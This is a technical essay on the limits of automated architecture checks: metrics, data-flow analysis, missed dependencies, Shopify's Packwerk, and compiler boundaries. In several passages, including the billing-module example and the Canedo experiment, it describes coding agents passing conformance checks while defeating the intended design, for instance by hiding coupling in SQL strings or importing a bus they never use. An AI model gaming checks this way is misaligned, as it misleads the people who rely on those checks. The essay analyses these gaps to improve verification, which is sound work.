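A measurement becomes a check only when somebody sets a limit. Often the limit is a tool's default or a number from a book, and *Longitudinal Evaluation of Open-Source Software Maintainability* (2020) describes the published thresholds for maintainability as debatable. In a sample run of archfit, the code passes because it breaks no blocking rule, even though it has 55 warnings and a coupling score of 43 out of 100. It would have failed if the team had set a minimum coupling score of 50.

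Instead of setting an absolute limit, a team can require that the metric not get worse. For example, archfit can fail a build when the score drops by more than a set amount. Like a baseline, this approach accepts whatever structure the code already had.

A better basis for a limit would be evidence that code beyond it costs more to maintain. Some evidence connects coupling with later cost. *The impact of software complexity on cost and quality* (2017) collected earlier studies and counted the data sets in which each metric correlated with maintainability. RFC, the number of methods that can run in response to a call to a class, correlated with it in eight of eight data sets. The number of calls to other classes correlated in six of six, the number of fields that hold objects of other classes in four of six, and the depth of a class in the inheritance hierarchy in only two of five.

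These results make coupling a reasonable warning sign, but they don't supply a threshold. The measures of maintenance effort are often rough. One common measure, described in *A Systematic Literature Review of Soft Computing Techniques for Software Maintainability Prediction* (2022), records only whether a class changed. Size also complicates the link, because a large class tends to have more dependencies and more code to change. And the worst scores don't necessarily identify the worst modules. *The Case for Explicit Coupling Constraints* (2013) cites Koru and Tian's analysis of two large open-source projects, which found that poor structural scores were associated with frequent change, but that the modules that changed most were not those with the worst scores.

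Evidence about the modular structure of whole systems is weaker. *Legacy Software Restructuring* (2012) accepted that some coupling metrics predict faults and maintenance effort, but found no clear proof that existing measures of modularity were useful. *The Mythical Good Software* (2025) questioned whether "high cohesion and low coupling", the principle behind most of these metrics, is accurate enough to guide design. (Cohesion is how closely a module's contents belong together.) There are still many metrics to choose from. In a 2026 review of 284 studies, Ahmad and colleagues found 357 metrics for architectural degradation.

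The metrics may not measure what their names suggest. In *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026) tested 63 of them with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that vary together. They derived the groups from Apache Maven, a Java project with about 1,300 classes, and tested them on 22 other projects. Only 24 of the metrics clearly measured the intended property.

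Coupling split into incoming and outgoing kinds, which the popular metric CBO combines. One tool's CBO mostly followed incoming dependencies, while another's mostly followed outgoing ones. A team that changes tools but keeps its old CBO limit may therefore be limiting a different kind of coupling. RFC had correlated with maintainability in every data set, but it was excluded because the groups explained too little of its variation. It may predict maintainability for reasons other than coupling.

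### When the number improves and the design gets worse

In *Making Software Metrics Useful*, Tempero and Ralph (2026) argue that many software metrics fail what they call the representation condition, under which comparing two measurements must give the same result as comparing the things themselves. Their example is measuring a flower garden's quality by counting its rocks. Gardens with rocks tend to be harder to manage, but a garden with fewer rocks isn't always better. They argue that researchers should combine several indicators of a property instead of looking for one best number.

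A metric from the software engineer John Lakos shows this in the shop. For each module, a tool counts the module itself and every other module it can reach through imports. The counts for the shop add up to 24. The tool divides this sum by the sum for a balanced binary tree of the same size, in which every module above the bottom row imports two others. For seven modules that sum is 17, so the shop scores 24/17, or 1.41. Lattix, which makes a dependency-analysis tool, quotes Lakos's typical range for a well-designed application as about 0.85 to 1.10, and describes a value well above 1 as a sign of excessive or cyclic dependencies.

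The team removes the imports from `storage/billing` to `service/billing` and from `service/billing` to `service/orders`. This leaves no cycles, and the score falls to 18/17, or 1.06, which is inside the range. Then the team adds the logging it always wanted by importing `audit/log` in both service modules. The score rises to 22/17, or 1.29, and a check with a limit of 1.10 fails. The quickest way to pass again is to delete the logging. Seven modules are too few for Lakos's range to mean much, but the same thing can happen in a system of any size, because the formula counts necessary and unnecessary dependencies the same way.

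An average can also improve when the code doesn't. Some tools rate a class by the average complexity of its methods. Arif and colleagues warn that good values then hide a bad one. For example, adding ten trivial methods to a class with one unreadable method makes the class look simpler.

### Types and data flow

An import shows that one module uses another but not what data passes between them. To check the data, a tool has to look inside the functions. A type checker compares each value with the type that the receiving function accepts. *Notes on Building Evolutionary Architectures* mentions Sorbet, a type checker for Ruby, as an atomic fitness function. The shop's team could give customers' email addresses their own type and let the log accept only plain text. The type checker would then report an error if code passed an address straight to the log. But if the code first converts the address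 to plain text, the check passes and the address still reaches the log.

A rule in ArchUnit's guide serves a similar purpose. It lets only methods with a security label use classes with sensitive data, because the system intercepts those methods to check the caller's privileges and obscure sensitive information. If the check passes, every method that calls such a class has the label. The check doesn't test whether the interception works or track where the data goes next, and a labelled method can return it to an unlabelled one.

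To follow the data further, a tool needs data-flow analysis. *Notes on Building Evolutionary Architectures* gives the rule that no personally identifying information may enter the logging system. To test this, a team marks the sources, where personal data comes in, and the sinks, where the code writes to the log. The tool then traces values from the sources through assignments, function calls and return values, and reports any route that reaches a sink. A pass means the tool found no route between the marked points, so if nobody marked delivery addresses as personal data, the check can pass even when the code logs them. The tool may also lose track of a value that the program saves to a database and reads back later.

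### Change history

Version control records which files changed in each commit, and the simplest checks on this record look for changes to sensitive code. At PenultimateWidgets, a fictional company that Ford and colleagues use as an example, a tool flags every change to the package that calculates tax so that auditors know what to read. If the tool flags nothing, nobody has changed that package since the last audit, though a change elsewhere could still have affected the tax calculation.

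Co-change analysis finds files that repeatedly change together. If *n*(*A*) is the number of commits that changed file *A*, and *n*(*A*, *B*) the number that changed both *A* and *B*, then *n*(*A*, *B*) / *n*(*A*) is the share of *A*'s changes that also involved *B*. Suppose `web/orders` and `storage/billing` don't import each other, but 12 of the 20 commits that changed `web/orders` also changed `storage/billing`. The share is 0.6. Perhaps both files contain a copy of the list of payment methods, so a developer who adds a method has to edit both. *The Case for Explicit Coupling Constraints* calls this the most insidious form of coupling, because no analysis of the source code can detect it.

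*A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (2018) used a heatmap to show which files had changed together between releases at the software company Brightsquid. A team could turn such co-change data into a check that reports, for example, any two files in different components that share at least ten commits and have no dependency in either direction. Passing the check would show only that no such pair had reached the limit so far. New code has no history, so the check cannot find a hidden connection when an agent creates it. Co-change analysis therefore works better as a regular report than as a condition for accepting a change.

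Commit history can also help interpret the other metrics. A module with many dependents does little harm if it never changes, as Martin has argued, and the commit history shows whether it has changed.

But if agents' larger commits bundle unrelated edits, the analysis will report connections that don't exist, and real ones will be harder to pick out. A commit that changes *k* files raises the count for *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of files, so one with 5 files affects 10 pairs and one with 20 files affects 190.

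## Which parts of a design can these checks not capture?

A dependency graph doesn't show how much one module has to know about another, and much of a design's quality depends on that. Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) demonstrated this with a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two.

### Two designs for the same index

The program builds a KWIC ("key word in context") index. It reads lines of text and produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. Then it prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The line "software design rules" gives three entries, which begin with "software", "design" and "rules".

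Parnas's first design has one module for each step (Input, Circular Shift, Alphabetizing and Output) and a Master Control module that runs them in order. Input packs the characters into memory, four to a machine word, and the later modules read that memory directly. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program roughly this way.

The second design adds a Line Storage module, and only this module contains the details of how the lines sit in memory. The others call its functions, for example to get the third character of the second word of line 5. Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the rest, so that a change to the decision affects only that module. Parnas listed five decisions that were likely to change, and compared how far each change would spread:

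| Decision that may change | Modules affected in the first design | Modules affected in the second design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | every module | Line Storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | every module | Line Storage |
| Storing an index of the rotations instead of their text | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
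| Sorting the whole list in advance | Alphabetizing, Output | Alphabetizer |

As modern programs with imports, the two designs might look like this:

```
First design              Second design

control -> input          control -> input
control -> shift          control -> shift
control -> sort           control -> sort
control -> output         control -> output
shift   -> input          input   -> lines
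sort    -> input          shift   -> lines
sort    -> shift          sort    -> shift
output  -> input          output  -> shift
output  -> sort           output  -> sort
```

Both designs have nine imports and no cycles, and in both the average module can reach three modules through imports, counting itself. A team could arrange either design in layers and write rules that it would pass. But a new storage format means rewriting one program from end to end and changing only one module of the other, and the import graphs don't show this difference.

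The designs differ in what the modules exchange. In the first, `shift` gets a block of packed characters from `input` and must unpack them. In the second, it calls a function in `lines` and gets a character back. The graph has an arrow in both cases. Parnas concluded that an orderly hierarchy of modules and a clean decomposition are both desirable but independent.

A stricter check that allowed modules to export functions but no data would catch this fault in the first design. But Parnas also found a mistake in the second design that such a check would miss, because it was in an interface made up entirely of functions. The Circular Shifter's interface specified a fixed order for the rotations, which the other modules didn't need. This ruled out a version that produced the rotations in alphabetical order from the start and left the Alphabetizer with nothing to do.

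Later researchers tried to make Parnas's argument computable. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues modelled the index program with dependency structure matrices and used methods from finance to estimate the value of being free to change each part. Their results agreed with Parnas's, although they had to extend the matrices. In *A Formal Model for Automated Software Modularity and Evolvability Analysis*, Cai and Sullivan (2012) treat modularity as a matter of dependencies among design decisions. They note that the field had no clear definition of such a dependency, and propose a mathematical one. A person still has to supply the decisions, because source code contains the option the team chose and usually nothing about the alternatives.

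### Coupling without an import

The seven-module shop reached a Lakos score of 1.06 once the team had removed two imports, from `storage/billing` to `service/billing` and from `service/billing` to `service/orders`. Suppose the first import was there so that saving a payment would trigger a receipt, and the second so that billing could mark an order as paid. A coding agent with the task of removing both imports might write this:

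```
// in storage/billing
run("UPDATE orders SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = ?", orderId)
publish("payment-saved", { orderId, amount })

// in service/billing
subscribe("payment-saved", p => sendReceipt(p.orderId, p.amount))
```

The first command is a string of SQL, the language of database queries, that changes the orders table directly. The other two use an outside library that passes messages by name. When one file publishes an event called "payment-saved", the library runs every function that has subscribed to that name.

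Both imports, the cycles and the upward dependency are gone. The score is 1.06, the same as if the team had separated the modules. The receipts still go out, so the functional tests pass too.

But the modules still rely on each other. If someone renames the event in only one of the two files, customers stop getting receipts, and the compiler reports nothing. If someone renames the `status` column, payments fail. And if the team later makes `service/orders` notify the warehouse whenever it marks an order as paid, these orders will never ship, because the SQL string bypasses that code. This coupling is harder to find than the old imports, where the compiler would at least have caught a renamed function.

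The event may still be an improvement, because `storage/billing` now works without `service/billing` and the team can test it alone or use it elsewhere. The SQL string is harder to defend, since it changes data that another module is responsible for. A tool that parses SQL could detect it, so the gap is partly technical, but someone would still have to specify that billing may not write to the orders table.

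### Properties that the graph leaves out

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list three ways in which modularity fails. A module may have to change because a module it uses has changed. It may also have to change when the other module hasn't, because it relied on how that module represents its data. Or one piece of the problem may be in two modules. Imports are some help in detecting the first failure but very little help with the other two.

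The shop's SQL string violates data ownership, the principle that each piece of data has one module in charge of changing it. VS Code's instructions for coding agents include a rule of this type. The editor's components save settings under text labels called storage keys. The rule forbids a component from using another component's keys "only to make changes to that component", and requires a proper interface for such changes.

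*ContextCov* describes how an agent might break the rule. While saving a user's preferences, the agent finds that another component already stores related settings and writes directly to that component's keys, such as the terminal's `terminal.integrated.fontSize`. According to *ContextCov*, file paths and import graphs cannot verify this rule because it concerns what the code is meant to do. The tool therefore uses a language model to judge whether the code breaks the rule, and the result is a warning that doesn't block the change.

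A team could check part of the rule mechanically by listing every key with its owner and searching the code for keys that appear in the wrong component. The word "only" is harder to check because the same line of code might break the rule in one change and respect it in another, depending on why the component uses the key.

Two modules can also share an assumption about order or format without either one importing the other. In the shop's new code, `amount` is a plain number. If `storage/billing` publishes it in cents and `service/billing` prints it as euros, a customer who paid €20 gets a receipt for €2,000. In Parnas's first design, Output works only if Alphabetizing has already finished.

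Duplication can make the dependency graph look better. If two files each contain the list of payment methods, for example, neither has to import it from the other. A dependency rule can encourage duplication, because an agent that may not import a function can pass the check by writing the function again. Tools that search for copied text find some duplicates, but two versions with different wording are much harder to match.

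Layering rules also don't detect a responsibility that is in the wrong place. If the admin page calculates discounts itself instead of getting them from `service`, it needs no extra imports and may need fewer. It therefore passes every layering rule even though it now contains business logic.

A missing abstraction is a module that the system needs but nobody has written. For example, ten pages of a shop may each contain a few lines that decide whether a user is allowed to see an order, when one module should handle permissions. The graph has no point for that module, so no existing arrow is wrong. Similarly, Parnas's first design lacks the Line Storage module that his second design has. A team can write a rule that requires the missing module only after somebody notices that it is missing.

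How well a design suits future changes depends on facts outside the program. Storing every price in a shop's code as a number of euros is simple and sensible if the shop will only ever sell in one country, but it is a problem if the owners plan to expand to Japan and Britain next year. Even a checker that analysed every line perfectly could not determine which is the case.

### The rules that architects write down

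In *Discovering architectural rules in practice*, a study cited by Ghimire and Damian, Buchgeher and Schröder (2019) examined three industrial projects. Besides dependency rules, the projects' architects stated kinds of rules that common conformance tools don't cover. The four representative tools that Buchgeher and Schröder tried could express only some of the architects' rules.

*Ontology-Based Architecture Enforcement* (Schröder, 2020) reports 56 rules that architects supplied for three projects. One project analysed financial software, another extracted business rules from old programs, and the third was a system for programming welding robots. They ranged from 26,000 to 490,000 lines of code. Only 20% of the rules restricted static dependencies. Another 40% were design rules, which prescribe how to build a part of the system, such as which pattern to use, or which parts developers should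 extend and which they should leave alone when they add a feature. The rest covered required functions, technologies, coding guidelines, code quality, and qualities such as memory use.

Schröder also tried to express four of the rules in three existing tools, including Terra and Valente's constraint language. A rule about which classes a web interface may use translated well. None of the tools could limit the number of methods in a class. Another rule required every web interface to have a matching client, which is code that other programs use to call it. The closest rule the tools could express was that the interface must depend on the client, which Schröder considers a different claim. In such a case, the check can pass without the team learning whether the code follows the architect's rule.

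Schröder's own rule language, which resembles English, did much better and expressed 44 of the 56 rules. A rule counted as expressed if the architect agreed that the formal sentence kept the original meaning, but a program could not verify all of those sentences against the code. Four rules didn't fit the language, some of them because they involved timing. One required the system to clear its database caches whenever it parses a new module. The language could express that parsing must clear a cache, but not when.

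The remaining eight rules were not worth formalising. Some prescribed a technology that the whole project obviously used, so any violation would have been noticed. Others could not be broken because the project's framework already enforced them. There were also non-goals, such as a statement that certain packages need not be safe for several processes to use at once.

All three projects came from people at one research centre, and Schröder says that three are too few to generalise from. The 20% is also an underestimate of what automatic checks can cover, since a linter can count methods or ban a library. But the study started from rules that architects had written down, so it leaves out everything they would notice in a code review but had never put into words.

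### High compliance without the architecture

An experiment in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) allows a direct comparison between an automated architecture score and an AI judge. Canedo, who works at Siemens, designed a small task management system with seven components: a router that receives web requests, five services (for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications) and an event bus that passes messages between the services. The services could communicate only through the bus and could not touch each other's data.

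Canedo mainly tested whether the format of the instructions matters, writing the same architecture in five formats: plain prose, diagrams with a list of constraints, a formal description of the web interface, the C4 notation for architecture models, and TypeScript contracts. The contracts gave the exact types and functions of each service, along with ArchUnit-style rules. Six models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) each built the system from scratch three times per format, for a total of 90 trials. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

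A checker searched each finished program for forbidden imports and calculated a compliance score. Sonnet 4.6 also rated each program from 1 to 10 on adherence to the architecture, compliance with the constraints, completeness and code quality. It was not told which format the agent had received.

Sonnet's average ratings varied little across the five formats, by at most 0.17 points. For the other five models, the gap between the best and worst format was 0.83 to 2.42 points (0.92 for GPT-5). Gemini Flash built only a third of the required web routes from prose but all of them from the TypeScript contracts. The contracts were also the only format in which all six models reached 100% automated compliance. Yet Gemini Pro's three programs from those contracts got an average overall rating of 4.50, the lowest of all 30 combinations of model and format. That rating includes completeness and code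 quality, so architecture may not explain all of it, but the compliance checks found no problem.

Canedo also ran three extra trials in which Sonnet got the list of features and routes but no architecture at all. The table compares them with Sonnet's three trials from prose:

| | No architecture given | Architecture in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden imports found | 0 | 0 |
| Automated compliance | 96.8% | 100% |
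| Judge: adherence to the architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
| Judge: compliance with the constraints | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Judge: overall | 5.08 | 8.42 |

None of the three programs had an event bus. All three worked, but they used simple request handlers that shared one data store, which is close to the opposite of the intended design.

The weights of the compliance score explain much of the result. The presence of the components, the communication between them, the constraints and the web routes count for 20% each, and data ownership and file layout for 10% each. The programs without guidance had eight of the nine components the checker looked for. If the score treats all nine equally, the missing one accounts for 20/9, or about 2.2, of the 3.2 points these programs lost. Canedo doesn't itemise the rest.

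The programs lost 3.2 points in total, so they got at least 16.8 of the 20 points for communication, even though the bus through which the services were supposed to communicate did not exist. They also got at least 6.8 of the 10 points for data ownership, even though they used a single shared store. This is probably because the checker mostly looks for forbidden imports, and a program without separate services has no imports between services.

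Some of this is a weakness of Canedo's checker, not of conformance checks in general. A rule that every service must import the event bus would have exposed the missing bus. But an agent could easily satisfy that rule without following the design, by importing the bus, publishing one event that nothing uses, and leaving the shared data store as it is.

In 11 of the 90 main trials, the checker found no violation but the judge rated compliance with the constraints at 5 or less. In some of these programs, the router called one service and passed the result to another, so the services worked together without using the bus. In others, the program passed one service object to another at startup, so the second service could call the first without importing it. The judge also missed a forbidden import that the checker had found, and gave that program a perfect 10 for compliance. The program tied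 for the highest overall rating in the experiment.

The written design was unclear in one place, so two careful human reviewers could easily disagree about the same code. When someone comments on a task, the notification has to reach the person responsible for the task, but the comment service is not allowed to query the task service to find out who that is. Canedo calls it a clean solution when the router supplies the missing information, but also lists coordination by the router among the violations the judge caught.

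The two judges' ratings differed. GPT-5 rated 30 of the programs again and returned usable scores for 28. Its overall ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with Sonnet's, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. For compliance with the constraints, the correlation was only 0.37, and GPT-5's ratings were on average 1.27 points higher. The number of disputed trials, 11, might have been different with GPT-5 as the judge.

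The samples are also small. Each combination of model and format had three trials, on one system, and Canedo reports no significance tests. Three programs that Sonnet wrote from the same diagrams scored 7.25, 8.75 and 9.50. The result for the programs written without guidance is more reliable than these numbers suggest, because anyone can confirm that a program has no event bus and compare that with a compliance score of 96.8%, without relying on a judge's opinion.

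Functional tests don't capture these parts of a design either. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) measured how often agents that fix reported problems in existing software also respect the project's design constraints. On one set of problems, the agents passed the tests in 70 to 76% of cases, but at most 50.2% of their fixes met all the constraints.

### Designing a system to be checkable

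Whether a check can capture a principle depends partly on how the team writes the code. In the shop, the event name is invisible to an import checker because it is a string. The team could define the event once, in a module of its own:

```
// in events/payment
export const paymentSaved =
    defineEvent<{ orderId: OrderId, amount: Cents }>()
```

Both billing modules now have to import `events/payment` to use the event, so the connection appears in the dependency graph, and a rule can limit which modules may publish or subscribe. If someone renames the event in only one place, the code no longer compiles. The `Cents` type also lets the compiler check the assumption about the format, as long as the receipt code doesn't accept a plain number.

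For the SQL string, the team could give each module its own database account and deny billing's account write access to the orders table. The database would then reject the command, however the code assembled the string. The error appears only when that line runs, so the team still needs a test that runs it.

Google's operating system Fuchsia has a comparable arrangement for files. According to Fuchsia's *Storage capabilities*, every component that uses a storage capability gets its own separate subdirectory and cannot reach other components' files. VS Code instead relies on an agent to read and obey a sentence about storage keys. Fuchsia also lets developers declare that two components share a directory, so somebody still has to choose the stricter option.

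The framework behind the welding-robot software in Schröder's study similarly let developers add parts of the user interface only through the main application, so the architect saw no point in a check. Parnas's Line Storage is an early version of the same idea. In a modern language, the module can keep its array private, and the compiler rejects any attempt to read it from outside.

Stricter designs have drawbacks. If billing can't write to the orders table, it can't save a payment and mark the order as paid in a single database transaction, so the team has to handle cases where one step succeeds and the other fails. A typed event needs another module and another import. Moving a boundary also takes more work once types, permissions and rules all depend on it, which matters if the boundary was in the wrong place.

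More of the design may become checkable. Koppel and Jackson (2020), in *Demystifying Dependence*, define software dependence in terms of causation and hope that their definition will lead to tools for kinds of dependence that used to be too abstract to check. Such a tool might detect that the two billing modules are connected through the event, even without a shared import. The team would still have to specify whether the connection is acceptable.

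### What undecidability implies

Computability theory sets another limit. Rice's theorem states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "This code never writes to the orders table" is a claim about behaviour, so a checker for it must, for some programs, raise a false alarm, miss a real write or fail to give an answer.

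The theorem doesn't affect rules about import lines, which a checker can test by reading the text. Useful checks of behaviour are also still possible. A team can accept some false alarms, or forbid SQL strings that the program builds at run time and inspect the fixed ones that remain. Human readers are no better at solving the general problem, and handle it by asking for code simple enough to judge.

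Parnas points out that his two index programs could conceivably be identical after assembly, because the designs differ in how they divide the work and in what each module's author needs to know. The programs would then behave identically, and even a perfect test of behaviour could not tell them apart, so this limit does not come from undecidability either. To choose between the designs, a team has to predict which decisions will change.

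## How many of the real dependencies do static tools see?

Even a simple import rule applies only to the dependencies the checker extracts, and static analysis misses many of the ways programmers can connect two modules.

### Connections without a fixed name

In the online shop, strict layering forbids `web/admin` from importing `storage/orders`. The page can still make the connection through a settings file:

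```
// in config/admin.json
{ "orderSource": "../storage/orders" }

// in web/admin
const source = await import(settings.orderSource)
```

The page still loads `storage/orders` at runtime, but the import now contains a variable instead of a path. A checker that compares paths with patterns therefore has nothing to compare, and the rule passes.

Java programs can do the same thing with reflection, which lets a program look up a class by name while it runs. A tool can usually follow the lookup if the name is fixed text in the code, but often can't if the program reads the name from a file or assembles it from pieces. Li, Tan and Xue (2017), in *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection*, found that existing tools either ignored reflection or handled only part of it. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026) gives a short program in which OPAL, an analysis framework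 for Java, misses a reflective call even with its full reflection settings and doesn't warn the user that the result is incomplete. In an earlier test that the paper cites, OPAL resolved only 6 of 16 reflection cases.

The paper's own tool, CGRizz, adds warnings to OPAL where OPAL can't resolve a call. The warnings don't recover the missing dependencies, but the user can then try another tool or rewrite the code. A team could also ban constructs that static tools can't resolve. For example, a linter can check the text alone and reject every import whose path is a variable.

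Dependency injection also hides connections. A class declares the interface it needs, and a framework supplies a matching object when the program starts. If `web/admin` asked for any `OrderSource` and the framework were configured to supply the one in `storage`, the page's code would mention only the interface. Teams often do this deliberately so that the page doesn't rely on how the storage code works, and they may disagree about whether the page still depends on `storage`. Gleirscher and colleagues report an extreme case in *On the Benefit of Automated Static Analysis*. One company's system connected all its components at run time and had almost no static dependencies between them, so the conformance check could not be used.

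Other gaps depend on what the checker reads. A build step may generate code, such as classes for each database table, after the checker has run or in a folder that the team has excluded. A call to another service often identifies its target only by a web address, and a call into another language may go through a layer that the checker can't parse. Two programs can also depend on the same database table without referring to each other, as with the shop's SQL string that marks orders as paid.

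### Missed dependencies and false alarms

Let *D* be the set of real dependencies and *E* the set a tool extracts. The tool misses *D* \ *E* and wrongly reports *E* \ *D*. Recall is the share of real dependencies the tool finds, |*D* ∩ *E*| / |*D*|, and precision is the share of its reported dependencies that are real, |*D* ∩ *E*| / |*E*|.

A checker can only compare the forbidden set *F* with *E*, so it reports *E* ∩ *F* instead of *D* ∩ *F*. When a rule forbids a dependency, missing it can let a violation pass, and wrongly reporting it can cause a false alarm. When a rule requires a dependency, these effects are reversed. For example, if `service` gets its audit log through dependency injection, a checker may report that the connection is absent even though the logging works.

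Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues (2017), in *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking*, measured how many dependencies ten conformance checkers miss. They wrote Java test code with 34 types of dependency, drawn from an inventory of those found in object-oriented programs. On average, the tools reported 77% of the dependencies in this code. In a second test, on one module of the open-source mind-mapping program FreeMind, they reported 72%. The tools differed widely, and all of them could be improved. The researchers also identified ten types of dependency that were hard to detect, and counted how often these occur in five open-source systems to show that the gaps matter in practice. The tools tested were an older generation, and current versions may do better.

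The share of violations a checker catches can differ from the 77% average recall, because a rule between two components fails as soon as the tool finds one forbidden dependency between them. If misses were independent, a tool with that recall would have a 23% chance of missing a single new forbidden dependency, but only about a 1% chance (0.23³) of missing all of three. In practice, a tool tends to miss the same types of dependency every time, so a connection that always uses one of those types can remain hidden however often it occurs.

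Newer checkers also miss dependencies. Ghimire and Damian reviewed 40 rules that their import checker had passed and found that it had missed violations in 5 of them, even though they counted only ordinary import statements.

Static tools have even more trouble with connections between services. Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, ran nine tools on 17 open-source Java applications. A microservice application consists of small programs that run separately and communicate over a network. Earlier researchers had drawn each application's structure by hand, which gave Schneider and colleagues a reference for counting both kinds of error. Eight of the tools were meant to find connections. Three of them worked reasonably well:

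| Tool | Real connections | Found | Missed | Reported but not real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2DFD | 385 | 320 | 65 | 27 |
| Attack Graph Generator | 324 | 279 | 45 | 432 |
| MicroDepGraph | 245 | 124 | 121 | 2 |

The totals differ because some tools could not analyse every application. Code2DFD had the best balance, with a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.92. MicroDepGraph almost never reported a false connection but missed about half of the real ones, so a clean result from it is only weak evidence that the design is intact. Attack Graph Generator had slightly higher recall than Code2DFD, but more than half of the connections it reported did not exist. A team that used it for a blocking check would probably soon start ignoring the failures.

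Of the other five tools, two found fewer than ten connections each and three found none. One of those three, RAD, had found connections in the application its developers used to evaluate it. This is a good reason for a team to plant a few known violations in its own code before it trusts a checker. Services were much easier to find than connections, and Code2DFD found 178 of 182 components. The applications were small to medium-sized and mostly followed common Spring framework patterns, so the tools may do worse on large commercial systems.

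How many dependencies a static tool sees also depends on the programming language. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) cites a study that compared static call graphs, which show which functions call which, with the calls 92 Android apps made while running. For 62 of the apps, the static graph missed some of those calls. The paper also cites work in which analyses that were sound for Java and Scala failed for Python and Ruby, partly because Python and Ruby programs rely heavily on reflection. However, import graphs are easier to extract than call graphs, because an import line can show that one file uses another even when a tool can't determine which function will run.

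### Packwerk at Shopify

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has tested in practice how much a clean static check guarantees. Its core product is a single, very large web application written in Ruby on Rails. In September 2020 the company released Packwerk, a static checker that divides such an application into packages and enforces the dependencies between them.

Rails code has few import lines because the framework loads a file automatically when the program first uses the name of a class in it. Packwerk looks for these names, which Ruby calls constants. As Shopify explained at the launch, the tool uses Rails naming conventions to work out which file defines a constant. For example, `Some::Nested::Model` should be in `models/some/nested/model.rb`. Packwerk then checks whether the package using the constant has declared a dependency on the package that contains the file. It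 records existing violations in a to-do file as a baseline.

Packwerk ignores constants that Rails doesn't load automatically. The team chose this design because it preferred missed dependencies to false alarms and expected that finding most references would be enough to improve the code.

The team's January 2024 retrospective on Shopify's experience with Packwerk lists several further gaps. The tool can't follow constants that a program creates while running, or constants in files that the program loads with explicit commands such as `require`. It also doesn't cover routes, which assign web addresses to code, or initializers, which run when the application starts.

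To find out how much this mattered, the team tried to make one package truly independent. It chose Platform, the low-level code that the rest of the program builds on and that should therefore depend on nothing else. The team extracted a smaller package from it, Platform Essentials, and worked until Packwerk reported no violations and the package had no dependencies. The team also found that Packwerk didn't clean up its to-do file once all the violations were gone. This bug had gone almost unnoticed for years, so the team concluded that it was probably the first to work through an entire to-do file.

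If the extracted dependencies had been complete, the application should have started with only this package loaded, but it did not. The team found more undeclared dependencies in initializers, environment files and code that Rails had not loaded automatically. After fixing these, it added an automatic step that ran the package's tests in isolation, which revealed faults that neither Packwerk nor the startup test had found. The work took many months, although a package without dependencies should have been the simplest case.

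Removing the violations also made some of the code harder to understand. The team relied heavily on inversion of control, in which low-level code calls whatever other packages have registered with it instead of naming them. The references then point in the permitted direction, but someone reading the low-level code can no longer tell directly what it will run. The team accepted this for the sake of isolation, and says such changes often make code more complicated.

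Some violations came from badly drawn package boundaries rather than bad code. A class called "shop billing settings" was in the billing package because of its name. But it also recorded whether a shop was fraudulent, which the program needs to know for every request, so the team moved it to the base of the dependency graph. Packwerk could report the references to this class, but not that the class was in the wrong package. Shopify originally divided the whole program by areas of commerce, such as Delivery and Checkouts, and the to-do files for these areas grew with every new feature. It now uses the areas to assign code to teams, and defines the packages inside them by what the code needs in order to run.

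Packwerk originally also had privacy checks. A package could put its public classes in an `app/public` folder, and any outside use of its other classes counted as a violation. The folder didn't fit the usual layout of a Rails application, and developers filled it with poorly documented code that nobody had meant to make public. The team's deeper objection was that the checks distracted developers from the dependency graph. If package A should not depend on package B, the dependency is wrong even when A uses only B's public classes. Shopify removed the privacy checks in version 3.0.

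The team has discussed removing Packwerk from the main program but still uses it to prevent new dependencies in the base layer and to divide up the work of fixing old ones. The retrospective covers one company and gives no count of missed dependencies, so recall can't be calculated from it. Its criticism is still credible because it comes from the team that built the tool.

### Boundaries in the compiler

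A team can also have the compiler reject forbidden dependencies. In Java, code outside a package can use a class only if the class is public, and the compiler enforces this for every ordinary reference. This removes most of the gaps that Pruijt and colleagues measured, because no separate checker has to extract the dependencies.

Package visibility is too coarse for many layering rules. Suppose a Java version of the shop has the packages `service.orders` and `service.billing`. To let billing use a class from orders, the team has to make the class public, and then `storage` can use it too. Java's newer module system is more precise, because each module lists the modules it needs and can export a package to particular modules only. The system also blocks reflective calls into packages that a module has neither exported nor opened, but only at run time.

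Shopify looked for similar protection in Ruby before it built Packwerk. Ruby lets developers make a constant private, but if they do so after defining it, Ruby doesn't check the first use. Gems, Ruby's installable libraries, declare their dependencies, but an application can use its gems' dependencies as if they were its own.

ArchJava, an extension of Java that Aldrich, Chambers and Notkin presented in 2002, lets developers declare the architecture in the program itself. They define components, give each one ports for the operations it offers or needs, and connect the ports. The compiler enforces communication integrity, which means one component can call another directly only if the declared architecture connects them. If the shop's developers connected `web` to `service` and `service` to `storage`, a direct call from `web` to `storage` would not compile.

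Components can still affect each other through shared data, and compiler rules for Java calls don't cover shared databases or requests to other services.

### Running a part on its own

The isolated run of Platform Essentials tested whether the code works when only its declared dependencies are present, which compilers and static checkers don't test. If the code tries to use anything else, it fails. In compiled languages, an isolated build already finds undeclared references, including those in generated code. Isolated tests also cover startup code, configuration files and reflection.

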